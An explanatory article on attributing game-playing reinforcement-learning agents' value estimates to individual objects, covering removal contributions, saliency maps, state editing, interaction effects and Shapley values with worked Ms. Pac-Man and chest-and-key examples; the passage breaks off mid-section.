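# Explaining the value estimates of game-playing reinforcement-learning agents by object

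## What does it mean to explain a value estimate by object?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Video games are convenient environments because they keep score and can be run repeatedly. Many game-playing agents also use a neural network to predict, at each moment, how much reward is still to come. This prediction is called the value estimate. An explanation by object divides the estimate among the objects in the game, showing, for example, how much a ghost lowers it and how much a cherry raises it.

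### States, rewards and forecasts

A *state* is the situation at one moment, as the agent receives it. For an agent that plays from the screen, the state consists of pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained the original deep Q-network on seven Atari games. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame doesn't show enough of the situation. An *action* is one of the moves the game allows, and those games allowed between 4 and 18. The *reward* was the change in the score.

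A value estimate of 3 rarely means three points on the scoreboard, even in this simple set-up. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This let them use one learning rate for all the games, but the agent could not tell a big reward from a small one. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) instead divided rewards by the largest one in the game, so that different objects would stay distinguishable. Other games have no such score. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In Crafter, the agent earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health goes up or down.

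A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions; $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The reward that the agent collects from time $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less, is the *return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Naderi and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value.

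Two averages of the return matter here. The value of a state is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right],$$

the return the agent would collect on average if it started in $s$ and kept to its policy. The value of an action is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right],$$

which fixes the first move as well: take $a$ now, whatever the policy would have preferred, and follow the policy after that. Each can be written in terms of the other:

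$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right].$$

The value of a state is the average value of the actions available there, weighted by how often the agent takes them. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The game and the policy determine $V^{\pi}$ and $Q^{\pi}$. The agent has no direct access to these values, so it uses a network trained to approximate them. The value estimate is the network's output, whether or not it is accurate.

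### One state of Ms. Pac-Man

In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Suppose the character stands at a crossing, with a cherry three steps to the left and a ghost further along the same corridor. A power pellet, which briefly makes ghosts edible, lies in the upward direction. The player has two lives left. All the numbers for this state are invented, including the rewards (1 for a dot, 5 for the cherry) and the discount factor of 0.9.

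The agent's Q-values are 10 for left, 8 for up, 5 for right and 4 for down. The value for left fits the formula above. The first step left eats a dot, for a reward of 1, and leads to a state with an estimated value of 10, so the formula gives $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. An explanation by object might look like this.

| Object | Contribution to Q(left) = 10 | Contribution to Q(up) = 8 |
|---|---|---|
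| Ghost | −3 | −1 |
| Power pellet | +2 | +3 |
| Cherry | +4 | +1 |
| Each of the two lives | +1 | +1 |

The cherry's +4 comes from a reward of 5 on the third step, which two steps of discounting reduce to $0.9^2 \times 5 \approx 4$. The ghost's −3 need not come from a penalty for being caught. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that its Ms. Pac-Man agent received a reward of zero on being caught. Under rewards like those, a ghost can lower the estimate only because a caught Ms. Pac-Man misses the dots and cherries she would otherwise have eaten.

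The contributions to Q(left) add up to 5, not 10. Dots, walls and everything else on the screen also affect the estimate, and even with those included, nothing said so far guarantees that the contributions add up to it.

### Which output is under explanation

For a deep Q-network the answer is a Q-value. The network has one output per action, so that, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it for a typical Atari design, a game with six actions gives six Q-values. Apart from occasional random moves for the sake of exploration, the agent takes the action with the largest one. There is no separate policy; the estimates are what the agent acts on. An explanation usually concerns the Q-value of the chosen action, here the 10 for left, though the same method works on any of the four. (Strictly, Q-learning aims at the return under the best possible play from the next step on,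 rather than under the agent's current habits.)

A2C and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, are actor-critic methods, in which one output, the actor, gives the policy and another, the *critic*, gives the value estimate. Li and colleagues describe A3C, a close relative of A2C, as having a policy layer with one unit for each action and a value layer with a single unit. The critic estimates $V$, one number for the whole state.

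The critic learns by regression. In the PPO set-up of *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an engineering application, training reduces the squared error between the critic's output and the returns the agent collected. The critic also serves as a baseline for the policy. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the average in that state, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. So the critic shapes the policy during training but does not choose moves. A trained PPO agent, unlike a deep Q-network, would play exactly the same if its value output were deleted.

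Suppose a PPO agent at the same crossing goes left 80 per cent of the time and up 20 per cent. With the Q-values above, the state is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 8 = 9.6$, and a good critic would output a value near that. If those probabilities stayed fixed, the ghost would lower the state's value by $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$. So "the ghost lowers the value by 3" and "the ghost lowers the value by 2.6" can both be right, if the first is about going left and the second is about being at the crossing.

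### Objects, contributions and heat maps

An *object* here is anything that the rules of the game distinguish. A remaining life counts, as does a pickaxe in the inventory of Naderi and colleagues' Crafter agent, along with the diamonds, water and cows on the map. One character in the game can also count as more than one object. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) sorts the contents of Ms. Pac-Man into things to eat and things to avoid, and a ghost moves from the second group to the first when it becomes edible.

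The person explaining the estimate decides how to divide the screen into objects. Li and colleagues made template pictures of the objects by hand and had a program search the screen for matches. The network may not divide the screen in a similar way. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) warn that their Ms. Pac-Man agent "has no knowledge of game rules" and has only learned to maximize reward, although it is tempting to describe it as seeking cookies and avoiding ghosts. One can ask how much a ghost adds to an estimate without assuming that anything inside the network corresponds to a ghost.

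A *contribution* is the signed amount of a value estimate that a method assigns to one object. The most direct method deletes the object from the input and subtracts the new estimate from the old one, so a positive contribution means that the object raises the estimate. The 2020 paper on Ms. Pac-Man subtracts in the opposite order, so its cherries should have negative contributions and its dangerous ghosts positive ones. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which order each paper uses.

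The older alternative is a saliency map, which is a heat map of pixels. In the version Li and colleagues describe, a program computes the derivative of the Q-value with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the estimate would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Their example, from a moment when the agent turns right, highlights a vague region of the maze. A viewer cannot tell from it which objects matter or why the agent went right.

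Blur is part of the problem with saliency maps, but even a perfectly sharp map would show how the estimate responds to changes that don't happen in the game. Nothing in Ms. Pac-Man makes one pixel of a ghost slightly brighter. Ghosts appear, disappear, move, and switch between edible and dangerous. The statement "The ghost lowers this estimate by 3" identifies an object that a player recognises and gives the direction and size of its effect, in the same units as the estimate. Someone who knows the rules can also dispute it. If a method reported that a dangerous ghost in the next square *raised* the estimate by 3, a player would want to know what had gone wrong. A bright smudge near the ghost would look reasonable whether the ghost raised or lowered the estimate.

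None of this makes the object version more accurate, since an explanation can be very clear and still describe the network badly. Iyer and colleagues first judged their object maps clearer than pixel maps by looking at them, which doesn't test accuracy.

### What the network computes, what the agent earns, why it acts

Taken literally, "the ghost lowers the estimate by 3" means that one of the network's outputs would be different if its input were different in a certain way. It doesn't imply that the ghost will reduce the agent's reward by 3, or that the ghost is why the agent moved as it did, although people easily read both claims into it.

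Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call the three matters predictions, outcomes and behaviour, and criticise earlier work for often conflating them. They give a small example in which the answers differ. A self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. It turns right, turns left at the next junction, and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to a route of the same length.

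Beechey and colleagues ask what the arrow contributes at the first junction, compared with a car or an observer that cannot see the sign:

- To behaviour, +0.25. Without the sign the car would turn right half the time, with it always, and the arrow and the distance share the increase of 0.5 equally.
- To the outcome, 0. Both turns lead to the same return.
- To the prediction, −0.25. An observer who does not know which junction the car has reached would guess 8.5, the sign brings the guess down to 8, and arrow and distance again share the difference.

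So the same arrow comes out positive, zero and negative, with no error anywhere.

Their noughts-and-crosses example shows that an object can matter to the outcome without contributing to the value estimate. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the correct value estimate is zero in every position and no square contributes to it. Yet when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks matter a great deal to the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

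Unlike the car's predictions, which were accurate by construction, a trained network's may be inaccurate. Li and colleagues note that deep Q-networks substantially overestimate action values in some games. Outside games, *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared the critic of a PPO-trained language model with returns averaged over sampled continuations. The critic's predictions scattered widely around those averages, and the step-to-step *changes* in its output had almost no correlation with the changes in the averages. The second result is more worrying because a contribution is itself a difference between two estimates, but it comes from text generation and doesn't show how large the error is for a critic in Ms. Pac-Man. Measuring how much the ghost actually lowers the expected return would require playing on many times from the crossing with the ghost and many times without it, then comparing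 the average returns.

Much of the literature tries to explain why an agent acts as it does. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of play or a single action; value estimates have no category of their own. But the choice of a move depends on how the Q-values compare, and an object's contribution to one Q-value does not show its effect on the others. In the invented crossing, the ghost makes the second-largest contribution to the value of going left, but removing it does not change the agent's choice, because left rises from 10 to 13 and up only from 8 to 9. Removing the cherry instead makes the agent go up, because left falls to 6 and up only to 7. Right and down do not have the highest value in either case.

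## How is one object's contribution measured?

The figures for the invented Ms. Pac-Man crossing came from comparing two states, one with the ghost or the cherry and one without it. To get such figures from a real network, a researcher has to make an input that lacks the ghost, run the network on it and subtract the resulting value estimate from the original one. Most of the difficulty is in making this input, because there are several ways to remove a ghost and the network may respond differently to each.

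### Painting an object out of the picture

Li and colleagues first presented their method, the object saliency map, in 2017, and Saulières still sets it beside the pixel map in surveying the field. It starts with *template matching*: a program slides each hand-made template picture across the screen and scores the fit at every position. Li and colleagues tried three scores and settled on the normalised correlation coefficient, which in its standard form is

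$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})(I_i - \bar{I})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})^2 \, \sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the template, $I_i$ is the brightness of the screen pixel underneath it, and the bars mark averages. A perfect match scores 1, and so does a uniformly brighter copy, because the formula subtracts the averages.

Atari games suit this technique because they draw the same figure in much the same way each time. Li and colleagues labelled the objects in 100 random screens from each of five games and compared the program's matches with their labels. Every match was a real object, but the program missed some objects. It found 96 per cent of the labelled objects in Freeway and Bank Heist, 92 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man and 88 per cent in River Raid.

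Next, the program paints over one object with the background colour and runs the network on the altered picture. If $s$ is the original state, $s_{-o}$ the state with object $o$ painted over, and $a$ the action the agent chose in $s$, then the object's contribution is

$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{-o},a).$$

An object's *removal contribution* is the agent's value estimate with the object present minus its estimate with the object removed. At the crossing, Q(left) is 10 with both the ghost and the cherry present, 13 without the ghost, and 6 without the cherry. The ghost's contribution is therefore $10 - 13 = -3$, and the cherry's is $10 - 6 = +4$. For an agent with a critic, the same subtraction works on the value of the state, $V(s) - V(s_{-o})$. Naderi and colleagues use it to measure the worth of water and cows in Crafter.

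Both terms must use the same action. Without the cherry, the agent would go up, which has a value of 7, so comparing the best values with and without the cherry would give $10 - 7 = 3$ instead of 4. That difference is also sensible, but it measures how much the agent loses when it can switch actions, and it is less informative about the value of going left.

*Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) subtracts in the opposite order, as does the 2020 paper on Ms. Pac-Man, so the ghost would get +3 and the cherry −4. Sundar also co-authored the 2018 paper by Iyer and colleagues, which keeps the original order, so the sign can differ even within one research group. In Sundar's maps, dark objects support the chosen action and light ones count against it, so a viewer who assumes that bright means good will misinterpret which objects support the action.

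Li and colleagues count $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, two for each object, one with it and one without it. But the run with every object present is the same each time, so $k + 1$ runs are enough. A screen with 20 objects needs 21 runs instead of 40. Each run of a deep Q-network returns the values of all its actions. Li and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent had nine actions, so those 21 runs would yield 180 contributions, one for each object and action pair.

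Li and colleagues also used template matching to give some of their networks *object channels*, which are extra layers of input, one for each type of object, with a 1 wherever an object of that type covers the screen and a 0 everywhere else. The channels mostly improved the agents' scores. The average score of one kind of deep Q-network rose from 2,029 to 2,453 points in Ms. Pac-Man, although another lost a few points in Space Invaders. To remove a ghost from the input of a network with object channels, one has to clear it from both the picture and the ghost channel, or the two will not match.

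### Gradients and blur

The pixel map that Li and colleagues compared with their own rests on a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation to the network around the current state $s_0$:

$$Q(s,a) \approx Q(s_0,a) + \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right|_{s_0} (s_i - s_{0,i}).$$

The map shows the derivatives, one per pixel. Computing it takes little compute, because one forward and one backward pass produce the whole map, however many objects there are.

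The derivatives for a ghost's body and its eyes could easily have opposite signs, so the signs alone don't show whether the ghost raises or lowers the value estimate. Multiplying each pixel's derivative by the amount that removing the ghost would change that pixel, then adding up the results over the ghost, gives one signed number per object. This number matches the removal contribution only if the network's output changes linearly all the way from "ghost" to "no ghost", which is a much larger change than the infinitesimal one a derivative describes.

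A gradient map can fail to show an object that affects the value estimate. Suppose a ghost fades in gradually, and the estimate falls from 13 to 10 by the time the ghost reaches half brightness, then stays at 10. At full brightness, the derivative with respect to the ghost's brightness is zero, so the map leaves the ghost blank, even though removing the ghost would raise the estimate by 3.

Sundar tried two refinements of the gradient map on Ms. Pac-Man, and both by design lose some information about whether an object raises or lowers the value estimate. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer and sets every negative value in the map to zero. Both maps therefore tend to omit a ghost that lowers the estimate.

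*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* avoids derivatives altogether and blurs the picture, one spot at a time. For a spot centred on a given location, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M,$$

where $I$ is the current frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, $M$ is a soft-edged mask that fades from the centre of the spot outwards, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The network then runs on the altered frame, and the score for that location is

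$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2.$$

The agent also carries a memory of earlier frames, which the notation here omits. The program computes a separate map for the policy from the squared change in the scores the network assigns to actions before converting them into probabilities. It places a spot every five pixels, so an 80-by-80 frame requires 256 spots and 257 runs. The same runs produce both maps because one network produces both outputs.

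As a Breakout agent trained, its policy became sensitive to the ball and paddle, while its critic became sensitive to the upper left corner of the screen, where the agent tunnels through the bricks. Explaining a value estimate therefore requires the critic's map rather than the policy's.

Even the critic's map doesn't measure each object's contribution. It takes half the square of the change in the estimate, so an object that lowers the estimate by 3 and one that raises it by 3 both score 4.5. Leaving out the square would keep the sign, but the number would still belong to a round spot on the screen, which might cover half a ghost and two dots. Blurring also differs from removal because it spreads the ghost's pixels around, which the paper describes as adding uncertainty about where things are. If an estimate depends on whether a ghost is in the corridor but not on exactly where, blurring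 the ghost might hardly change the estimate.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how much of a pixel map's relevance falls on objects, using 50 agents trained on each version of a custom Pong game. Gradient maps, a noise-averaged variant of them, and perturbation maps all put more than 60 per cent of their relevance on the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, put more on the objects, and the paper takes this as a reason to prefer it. This doesn't seem to me enough to show that the method is more accurate, since a network may really respond to the background, in which case a map that ignores the background is wrong.

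In Freeway and Space Invaders, Sundar used gradients to compute tiny disturbances that change the network's action. As the permitted size of the disturbance shrank, it ended up only on pixels that belonged to objects. This could still be consistent with the finding that the background has more total relevance than the objects, because the background covers most of the screen, and weak relevance spread over thousands of pixels can add up to more than strong relevance on a few small figures.

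Sundar also compared methods on one episode of Ms. Pac-Man. For each map, a program overwrote 9-by-9 squares around the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how far the network's preference for its chosen action fell. Object maps did best overall, though a method that searches for the smallest influential region came close in the early steps. This is only mild support for working with objects, because the test covers a single episode, concerns the choice of action more than the value, and overwrites patches of the picture, which is also how object maps get their scores.

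### What goes in the object's place

Li and colleagues filled the hole left by a removed object with the background colour, which leaves no trace if the background is uniform. On a patterned background, it leaves a flat patch with its own edges, and the network may respond to the patch. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* gives this as a reason for blurring instead, with the example that a grey square pasted into a photograph might make an image classifier more confident that the photograph contains an elephant.

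Sundar filled the hole by *inpainting*, which works inward from the edge of the hole and sets each pixel to a weighted average of the known pixels around it. This removes the hard edges, but the filled area is still a guess at what was behind the object. Suppose the ghost at the crossing stands on a dot that adds 1 to Q(left). With the ghost gone and the dot visible, Q(left) is 13. Paint or inpainting would leave a corridor with no dot, and Q(left) would be 12. The ghost's measured contribution would be −2 instead of −3, because the dot was removed too.

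Colour alone can have a large effect on some agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested agents on Atari games with altered graphics. In Boxing, an agent that plays from pixels averaged 96.31 in the normal game and −2.38 when the player was red and the opponent blue. In Amidar, a maze game, drawing the enemies as pigs barely affected the pixel agent (565 points before, 555 after), but drawing the player as a roller cut the agent's score to 150. These are game scores, not value estimates, so they don't measure how far a badly coloured patch would shift an estimate. They show that it's hard to predict which changes of appearance a network will tolerate.

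One quick check is to paint a ghost-sized patch onto an empty stretch of corridor and see whether the value estimate changes. If it changes by 2, a measured ghost contribution of −3 is not very reliable. Repeating the measurement with a different replacement is another way to find out how much of the result comes from the paint.

### How much to remove

Li and colleagues' agents received four frames at a time, and the program located objects only in the last one. Painting the ghost out of only that frame leaves it in the other three, so the input depicts a ghost that has just vanished. To depict a corridor with no ghost, the program would have to find the ghost in all four frames and paint it out of each. A player who asks what the ghost contributes probably has the corridor with no ghost in mind.

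This problem is worse for agents with a memory. The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* received one frame at a time and kept information from earlier frames in its memory. The method blurs only the current frame, so any information about the ghost already in memory remains. Naderi and colleagues' Crafter agent is much easier to study because it acts only on the current observation.

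Removing objects one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose two of the four ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man block the same corridor. Removing either one leaves the corridor blocked and the estimate at 10, while removing both raises it to 13. Each ghost has a removal contribution of 0, although together they lower the estimate by 3. Dividing the 3 between them requires a different method. Li and colleagues remove objects one at a time. Naderi and colleagues replace every visible diamond at once, so their result measures the visible diamonds as a group and would miss the difference between a near diamond and a far one. The group approach also fails for common materials. Stone is everywhere in Crafter, so replacing all of it would change much of the map.

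Errors in finding objects also distort the measurement. An object that the program misses gets no contribution and stays in the picture while the program removes the others. Sundar replaced hand-made templates with a segmentation program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, but this program merges any group smaller than five pixels into its surroundings. It could therefore miss the ball in Pong or a missile in Space Invaders, which *OCAtari* (2023) reports are smaller than four pixels.

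OCAtari is a software tool that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory. Its developers compared its object lists with what image processing found on the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, the lists contained over 99 per cent of the objects on the screen, but with a trained agent playing, only 72 per cent of the listed objects matched something visible. The developers attribute this to blinking, as the game doesn't draw every ghost in every frame. A program that painted over listed objects would therefore sometimes paint over nothing and report a contribution near zero.

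Blinking also affects the choice of which frames to edit. An agent trained on the raw screen was trained on many frames in which a ghost is briefly missing but still in the game. Painting the ghost out of only the last frame may look like another blink and may barely change the value estimate. Some Atari set-ups merge neighbouring frames to stop the flicker, so the ghost's measured contribution can depend on a preprocessing step unrelated to the explanation.

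In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Pac-Man stands to the right of a ghost, and the agent goes left, towards it. The object map highlights a dot beyond the ghost but not the ghost itself, and they conclude that the agent didn't notice the ghost. They may well be right, but the ghost would also be blank on the map if the object detector had missed it, and might be if the mask had covered only one frame.

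### Editing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, make a more basic objection to masks. A game has a hidden state, such as the positions of the ghosts and the number of lives, and a drawing routine turns that state into pixels. A mask changes the pixels but not the state, so it can produce a picture that the routine would never draw. The network trained only on pictures the routine drew, so nothing in its training determines what it should output for such a picture. Atrey and colleagues propose changing the state instead and letting the game draw the picture. Deleting the ghost from the state makes the routine draw the corridor without it, including any dot the ghost had covered.

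Removing an object is awkward in the original Atari software, so Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch for *Toybox*. A researcher can pause a Toybox game at any point, export its state as structured text, edit the text and resume. Deleting all the enemies in Amidar takes one line of code. In Space Invaders, Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields that protect the player to see whether an agent would hide behind the remaining one more often, but it kept to its usual places. They recorded positions and scores, not value estimates, but running a critic on the frames before and after the edit would give the removal contribution of the two shields.

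Toybox also lets researchers compare the average returns with and without the ghost. Painting the ghost out of a frame doesn't allow this comparison, because the ghost is still in the game and reappears in the next frame. Even an edit to the game state can be undone. Enemies in the original Amidar appear to follow a fixed list of positions, so if a researcher moves one, it jumps to the next position on the list at the following step. Tosch and colleagues therefore added other movement rules that start from the enemy's current position.

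Tosch and colleagues rebuilt Atari games in Toybox without access to the source code, and their frames differ slightly from Atari's. Agents trained in Toybox reached scores similar to those of agents trained on the originals, which suggests that the games are about equally hard. But a network trained on Atari frames may give different estimates on Toybox frames, so it is safer to train the agent in Toybox too.

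OCAtari modifies the original games by overwriting their memory, and used this method to produce a version of Space Invaders without shields. It located the relevant bytes by tracking which ones changed along with an object's position, and by altering bytes to see what happened on the screen. Overwriting doesn't always work, because the game stores some values that it never reads again, and changing one of those has no effect on the next state. Where it works, it avoids the problem of a rebuilt game. It also suits objects like remaining lives, since one can change the counter and let the game draw the icons.

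In Naderi and colleagues' version of Crafter, the agent doesn't receive pixels at all. Its input is a list of symbols that state which material is on each tile, which creatures are nearby and what the inventory holds. Removing a pickaxe means changing one inventory entry. There are no edges to smooth and no colours to match. But a tile still has to contain something, so the choice of replacement doesn't go away:

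| Object | Replacement | What the comparison leaves in or brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond or iron | Stone | Stone blocks the way as before, but the agent can mine it |
| Water | Grass | The agent can walk across grass |
| Cow | Nothing | The ground under the cow stays as it was |
| Ripe plant | Unripe plant | The unripe plant may ripen later |

Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that stone is not a completely neutral replacement. The plant shows most clearly how the choice of replacement affects the result. A ripe plant was worth 0.652 more than an unripe one on average. An unripe plant may still become food, so this figure measures the value of being able to eat the plant now. Replacing the plant with bare ground would measure something different and probably give a larger number.

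Editing the state produces a screen the game could draw, but not necessarily one the agent would ever encounter. For example, Space Invaders allows a screen with a full first wave of aliens and no shields, but ordinary play would hardly ever lead there. A network's estimate for a situation it has never encountered may be no more reliable than its estimate for a badly painted screen.

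## How can a value be divided among several objects?

Removing objects one at a time gives a contribution of 0 to each of two ghosts that block the same corridor. It can also err by giving each of two objects full credit for the same gain, so that their contributions add up to much more than the objects are worth together.

### Why removal contributions don't add up

Suppose a game rewards the player for opening a chest, and the chest needs a key. An agent's value estimate depends on whether the key and the chest are present. The estimates for the four possible combinations are invented.

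| Objects present | Value estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Chest only | 0.2 |
| Key only | 0.1 |
| Both | 1.0 |

The chest alone adds nothing to the value estimate because the agent can't open it without the key. The key alone lowers the estimate a little, perhaps because the agent wastes time looking for a chest.

With both objects present, removing the chest takes the estimate from 1.0 to 0.1, so the chest's removal contribution is 0.9. Removing the key takes it from 1.0 to 0.2, so the key's is 0.8. These add up to 1.7, but the two objects together raise the estimate by only 0.8. Neither subtraction is wrong. The agent loses the contents of the chest whichever object goes, so the two subtractions count the contents twice. (A diamond and the pickaxe needed to mine it have the same relationship in Crafter.)

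The amount of double counting is the *interaction* between the objects:

$$I = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{chest}) - V(\text{key}) + V(\text{neither}) = 1.0 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9.$$

For any two objects, the removal contributions add up to the total change plus $I$. Here the sum is $0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7$. It equals the total change only if $I$ is zero, that is, if each object changes the estimate by the same amount whether or not the other is there.

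The same formula applies to the ghosts. The estimate is 13 with no ghosts and 10 with one or both, so $I = 10 - 10 - 10 + 13 = 3$. The total change is −3, and adding 3 gives the misleading sum of 0. Someone who saw two zeros on an object map would probably conclude that the agent ignores ghosts.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues criticise methods that disturb one part of the picture at a time for ignoring such joint effects. They measured how well the parts of the picture that a map marks as important reproduce the agent's original action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the blurring method of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* scored 46.1 per cent and their own method 98.7 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they trained it to find regions that reproduce the agent's action. It also concerns actions, so it doesn't show how badly removing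 objects one at a time divides a value estimate.

### Averaging over the order of arrival

Another way to divide the 0.8 is to start with neither object and add them one at a time. If the chest comes first, it adds 0 and the key then adds 0.8. If the key comes first, it adds −0.1 and the chest then adds 0.9. The two amounts sum to 0.8 in either order, but the split differs. Averaging the two orders gives the chest $(0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45$ and the key $(0.8 - 0.1)/2 = 0.35$, which also add up to 0.8.

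These averages are *Shapley values*. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Here the objects take the place of the people. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ objects and $v(C)$ the value estimate when only the objects in the group $C$ are present. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

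The bracket is what object $i$ adds when the objects in $C$ are already there. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those objects come before $i$.

With two objects, each object's result is always its removal contribution minus half the interaction. The chest gets $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$ and the key gets $0.8 - 0.45 = 0.35$. Each ghost gets $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$, so the ghosts share the loss equally.

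Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law. If all three vote in favour, the law still passes if any one of them withdraws, so every removal contribution is zero. However, each party, including the one with 2 seats, has a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions:

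- *Efficiency*: the contributions add up to the difference between the value with all the objects and the value with none.
- *Symmetry*: two objects get the same contribution if they are interchangeable in every group.
- *Nullity*: an object gets zero if adding it never changes the value of any group.
- *Linearity*: if one value is a weighted sum of two others, each object's contribution is the same weighted sum of its contributions to those two.

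Nullity does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the 0.8 equally among everything in the room would satisfy those three properties. If the room also held a decorative torch, the chest, the key and the torch would get about 0.27 each. Nullity rules out this division because it gives credit to the torch.

Efficiency does not divide the starting value among the objects. The chest and the key together account for 0.8 of the estimate of 1.0, and the other 0.2 is the starting value, which is what the agent expects with neither object.

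Shapley values are better for dividing up a total, but removal contributions are better for predicting the effect of an edit. The chest's removal contribution of 0.9 is the amount the estimate falls when a researcher takes the chest away. Its Shapley value of 0.45 is an average over two situations, and the chest doesn't add 0.45 in either of them. No single change to the game lowers the estimate by that amount.

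Shapley values also depend on the list of objects. Suppose the room has a spare key that opens the same chest, so the estimate is still 1.0. The chest's Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.6, and the two keys get 0.1 each. If the researcher instead treats the keys as one object, the chest gets 0.45 and the keys get 0.35 together, as before. The keys' total is therefore either 0.2 or 0.35, even though the network and the screen are the same. Anyone who reports Shapley values needs to say what counted as one object.

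### Chess pieces

Researchers have recently applied both kinds of contribution to chess, where the objects are easy to identify and removing one leaves an ordinary empty square. A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Its evaluation serves much the same purpose as a value estimate, even if the engine didn't learn by reinforcement. *PAWN* (2026) defines a piece's value as the engine's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation with the piece removed. This is the removal contribution, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The paper excludes kings and any other piece whose removal would produce an illegal position.

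*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, which it estimates with SHAP, a widely used method. The paper converts the engine's evaluation into a probability that White wins, then divides that probability among the pieces on the board.

This conversion can change the contributions greatly. Suppose White is two queens ahead, and the engine's score of 1,800 centipawns converts to a 99.9 per cent probability of winning. Removing one queen might reduce these to 900 centipawns and 99 per cent. That queen is then worth 900 centipawns but less than one percentage point of winning probability. On the probability scale, the two queens are like the two ghosts, because either is enough. Shapley values would give each queen more credit on this scale than removal does, since in some orders a queen is added when the position is level.

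Shapley values would also require evaluations of boards with very few pieces. *PAWN* can skip the occasional illegal position, but a Shapley calculation needs a value for every group of pieces, including some that are illegal because the side that has just moved would be in check.

### What an absent object leaves behind

Sparse states are a problem in other games too. The Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight. On a screen with 20 objects, the comparison between the full screen and the screen without the ghost therefore gets a twentieth of the weight. All the other comparisons use screens that lack other objects as well, and half of the total weight goes to comparisons in which fewer than ten of the other objects are present. If a network's estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar screens, a Shapley value may contain more of that error than a single removal does.

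Beechey and colleagues avoid making up screens by treating a missing feature as *unknown* instead of absent. (A *feature* is one item in the agent's description of the state, such as a coordinate or whether it holds a key.) They average the value estimate over the states that the agent really visits and that match what is known:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{V}(s').$$

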